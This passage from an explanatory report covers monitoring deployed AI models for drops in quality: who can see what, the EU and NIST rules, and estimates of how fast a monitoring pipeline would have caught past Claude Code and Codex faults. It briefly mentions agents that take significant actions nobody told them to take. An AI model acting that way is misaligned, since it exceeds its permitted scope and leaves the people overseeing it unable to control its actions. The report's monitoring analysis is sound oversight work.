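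The paper suggests having judge models screen the outputs and people review the flagged ones. Reviewers would then never see the errors that the judges miss, so the hospital would also need people to review a random sample of unflagged outputs. The paper lists tokens and response time per query as signs that a model's behaviour may have changed, but it does not adjust them for the difficulty of the query. Kellogg and colleagues have not tested their proposal in a hospital.

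They do raise a practical problem with rolling back. If staff have stopped practising a task because the model does it, the hospital can't easily switch the model off. They propose having professionals regularly do the most important tasks without AI.

### What providers, customers and outside testers can see

No single party can run the whole pipeline. Providers see the hardware, the routing, the full reasoning traces and the date of every change they make, and they have enough traffic to study small slices of it. But they often can't see whether an answer was useful, because the evidence is in the customer's records, such as a refund that staff reverse a month later or a bug that appears after a product launch. Rao and colleagues add that contracts and privacy law may stop companies from sharing logs that would help.

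Customers know those outcomes and control their own prompts, tools and documents. They can count tokens and tool calls, as Vanik did, but they can't tell which server handled a request and may not know when the provider updated the model. A company's records also omit work employees do through personal AI accounts.

An outside tester such as MarginLab runs the same tasks every day, so a change in users can't affect its results. It can also test several providers the same way and publish the results. But it tests only its own tasks, so its results are weak evidence about long sessions, unusual computers or the problems a particular customer brings.

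Each party therefore needs evidence from the others. Anthropic said it was ultimately able to find the Claude Code faults because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. A useful customer report would include the request identifier, the time, the program version and a task that fails repeatedly. The provider could use the identifier to look up the hardware and routing. However, participants in NIST's workshops said it isn't always clear where to report a model's bad behaviour.

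Customers can also pool their results. Kellogg and colleagues propose a "monitoring commons" in which hospitals that use the same models share findings but not patient data. Detecting a four-point fall from 58% takes about 1,200 scored answers. Ten hospitals that each scored 120 answers a month could detect it in one month, while one hospital would need ten. This works only if the hospitals score the same kind of task in the same way and the fault is in the model they share.

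### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow a written monitoring plan after release. The original text (European Union, 2024) set a deadline of February 2, 2026 for a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by September 2, 2027. The obligations for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

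In the United States, NIST has described the problem but has not set a method. The unsolved problems Rao and colleagues list include detecting drift, agreeing on baselines and obtaining correct answers for comparison. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring, evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, which is a different problem from a loss of quality.

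### Running the design against past faults

Applying the pipeline to the known faults can only be a thought experiment. The providers published how much traffic some faults affected, but mostly not how much quality fell. The losses in the table are therefore assumptions, as are the affected shares of traffic, except for the two misrouting figures. The table also assumes that answers are good 90% of the time when nothing is wrong, or 70% of the time on hard tasks. The counts are roughly what the operator needs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall from a known baseline.

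| Fault | Assumed effect | Fall in the average | Scored answers needed, all traffic | Scored answers needed, right slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, first weeks | 0.8% of requests lose 20 points | 0.16 points | 276,000 | 20 |
| Misrouting, worst hour | 16% of requests lose 20 points | 3.2 points | 700 | 20 |
| Lower effort default | Hard tasks on the default setting, 16% of traffic, lose 8 points | 1.3 points | 4,300 | 260 |
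| Stale-session bug | 5% of sessions lose 15 points | 0.75 points | 12,500 | 30 |
| Length limit in the prompt | All sessions lose 3 points | 3 points | 800 | 800 |

With 500 scored answers a day, the early misrouting would take about a year and a half to show in the overall average. About four of those answers a day would come from misrouted requests, so an operator who grouped answers by server type would have enough to detect the problem in that slice in five days. The stale-session bug would take 25 days to show in the average, longer than the 15 days it lasted, but less than two days to show in its slice. The lower effort default would take nine days to show in the average and about one in its slice, because the weighted sample contains 240 tasks from that slice a day.

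This estimate is too favourable to the pipeline, because each slice was chosen with knowledge of the fault. An operator who didn't know where to look might watch 100 slices. Keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5% would then require about 2.4 times as many answers per slice, lengthening the wait to about 12 days for the misrouting and three days for the stale sessions. An imperfect judge could more than double the required number of answers again. The misrouting slice would probably still have raised an alarm before the first fix, which came 30 days after the bug began, but with much less time to spare.

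For the misrouting, counting short requests on servers meant for long contexts would have worked better than a quality score. There should have been none, so an alarm could have sounded on the first day if their share of traffic jumped from zero to 0.8%. The pipeline would have needed to log both request length and server type, and flag that combination as suspicious.

A customer couldn't see which type of server handled a request, so they would have had to send probes. Because the routing was sticky, 100 probes in one conversation would mostly have reached the same server, so each probe would have needed a new session. Even with separate sessions, 100 probes in the first weeks had only a 55% chance of reaching at least one wrong server. At the peak, a customer would have needed about 700 probes within the hour to notice the fall in quality.

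Anthropic hasn't published the affected share for the two token faults of August 2025, so there is no average to calculate. According to Anthropic, neither fault affected Claude on other companies' clouds, so customers could have seen a gap by sending the same probe set directly to Anthropic and through one of those clouds. The probes would have to run on busy production servers, because the compiler bug depended on how many requests a server was processing together. A stray Thai word in an English answer is easier to catch, because a program can count unexpected characters in every answer. Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process.

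The lower effort default would have produced the clearest pattern in the table of joint changes. From March 4, 2026, reasoning tokens would have fallen at each complexity level, and quality would have fallen mainly on hard tasks. Anthropic had made this change on purpose, so it needed an estimate of the quality loss on hard tasks rather than an alarm. Its internal finding that medium effort was only slightly worse on most tasks didn't provide that estimate, but a two-week trial on a random share of sessions could have. Comparing users who kept the default with users who switched back to high effort would mislead, because people probably choose high effort for their hardest work.

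To catch the stale-session bug, an operator needs to look separately at sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Here too, a count might have revealed the bug faster than a score. The bug made the harness miss the cache repeatedly, so the cached share of input would have dropped in those sessions, and an operator can measure that share on all traffic without a judge. A suitable probe starts a task, waits more than an hour, and then sends several more messages that depend on the agent's earlier decisions. It has to run on the public version, with the same experiments that ordinary users have.

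The length limit applied to everyone and did each user little harm, so slicing the data would not have made it easier to find. The best check is to run the same broad set of probe tasks with and without the instruction, and to score the results by tests passed rather than by a judge model. Engineers should remove the instruction from the complete prompt instead of testing it alone, because Anthropic found that it did damage in combination with other prompt changes. Opus 4.7 launched on the same day, which would have confused any before-and-after comparison of that model's live traffic. The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6, so sessions that stayed on the older model offered a cleaner comparison.

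Detecting Codex's known faults requires grouping the data differently. Performance fell each time Codex compacted (summarised) a session, so an operator has to group sessions by number of compactions. Finding the weaker hardware required evaluations on each type of machine. The bug that made the model switch languages affected under 0.25% of sessions, so even a 50-point drop in their quality scores would lower the average by only about 0.13 points. A program that detects sudden changes of language is a better monitor for this bug than a quality score.

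Most of the pipeline would have missed the library settings that Codex began deleting in October 2025, because the affected programs usually still gave correct results, only more slowly. Recording how long each command takes, grouped by Codex version and type of computer, would help detect the slowdown, but OpenAI could collect those times only if Codex reported them from users' machines. A customer with an affected computer could have timed the same calculation before and after updating to version 0.43.0, and a slowdown as large as the one johnzfitch measured would have been clear without statistics.
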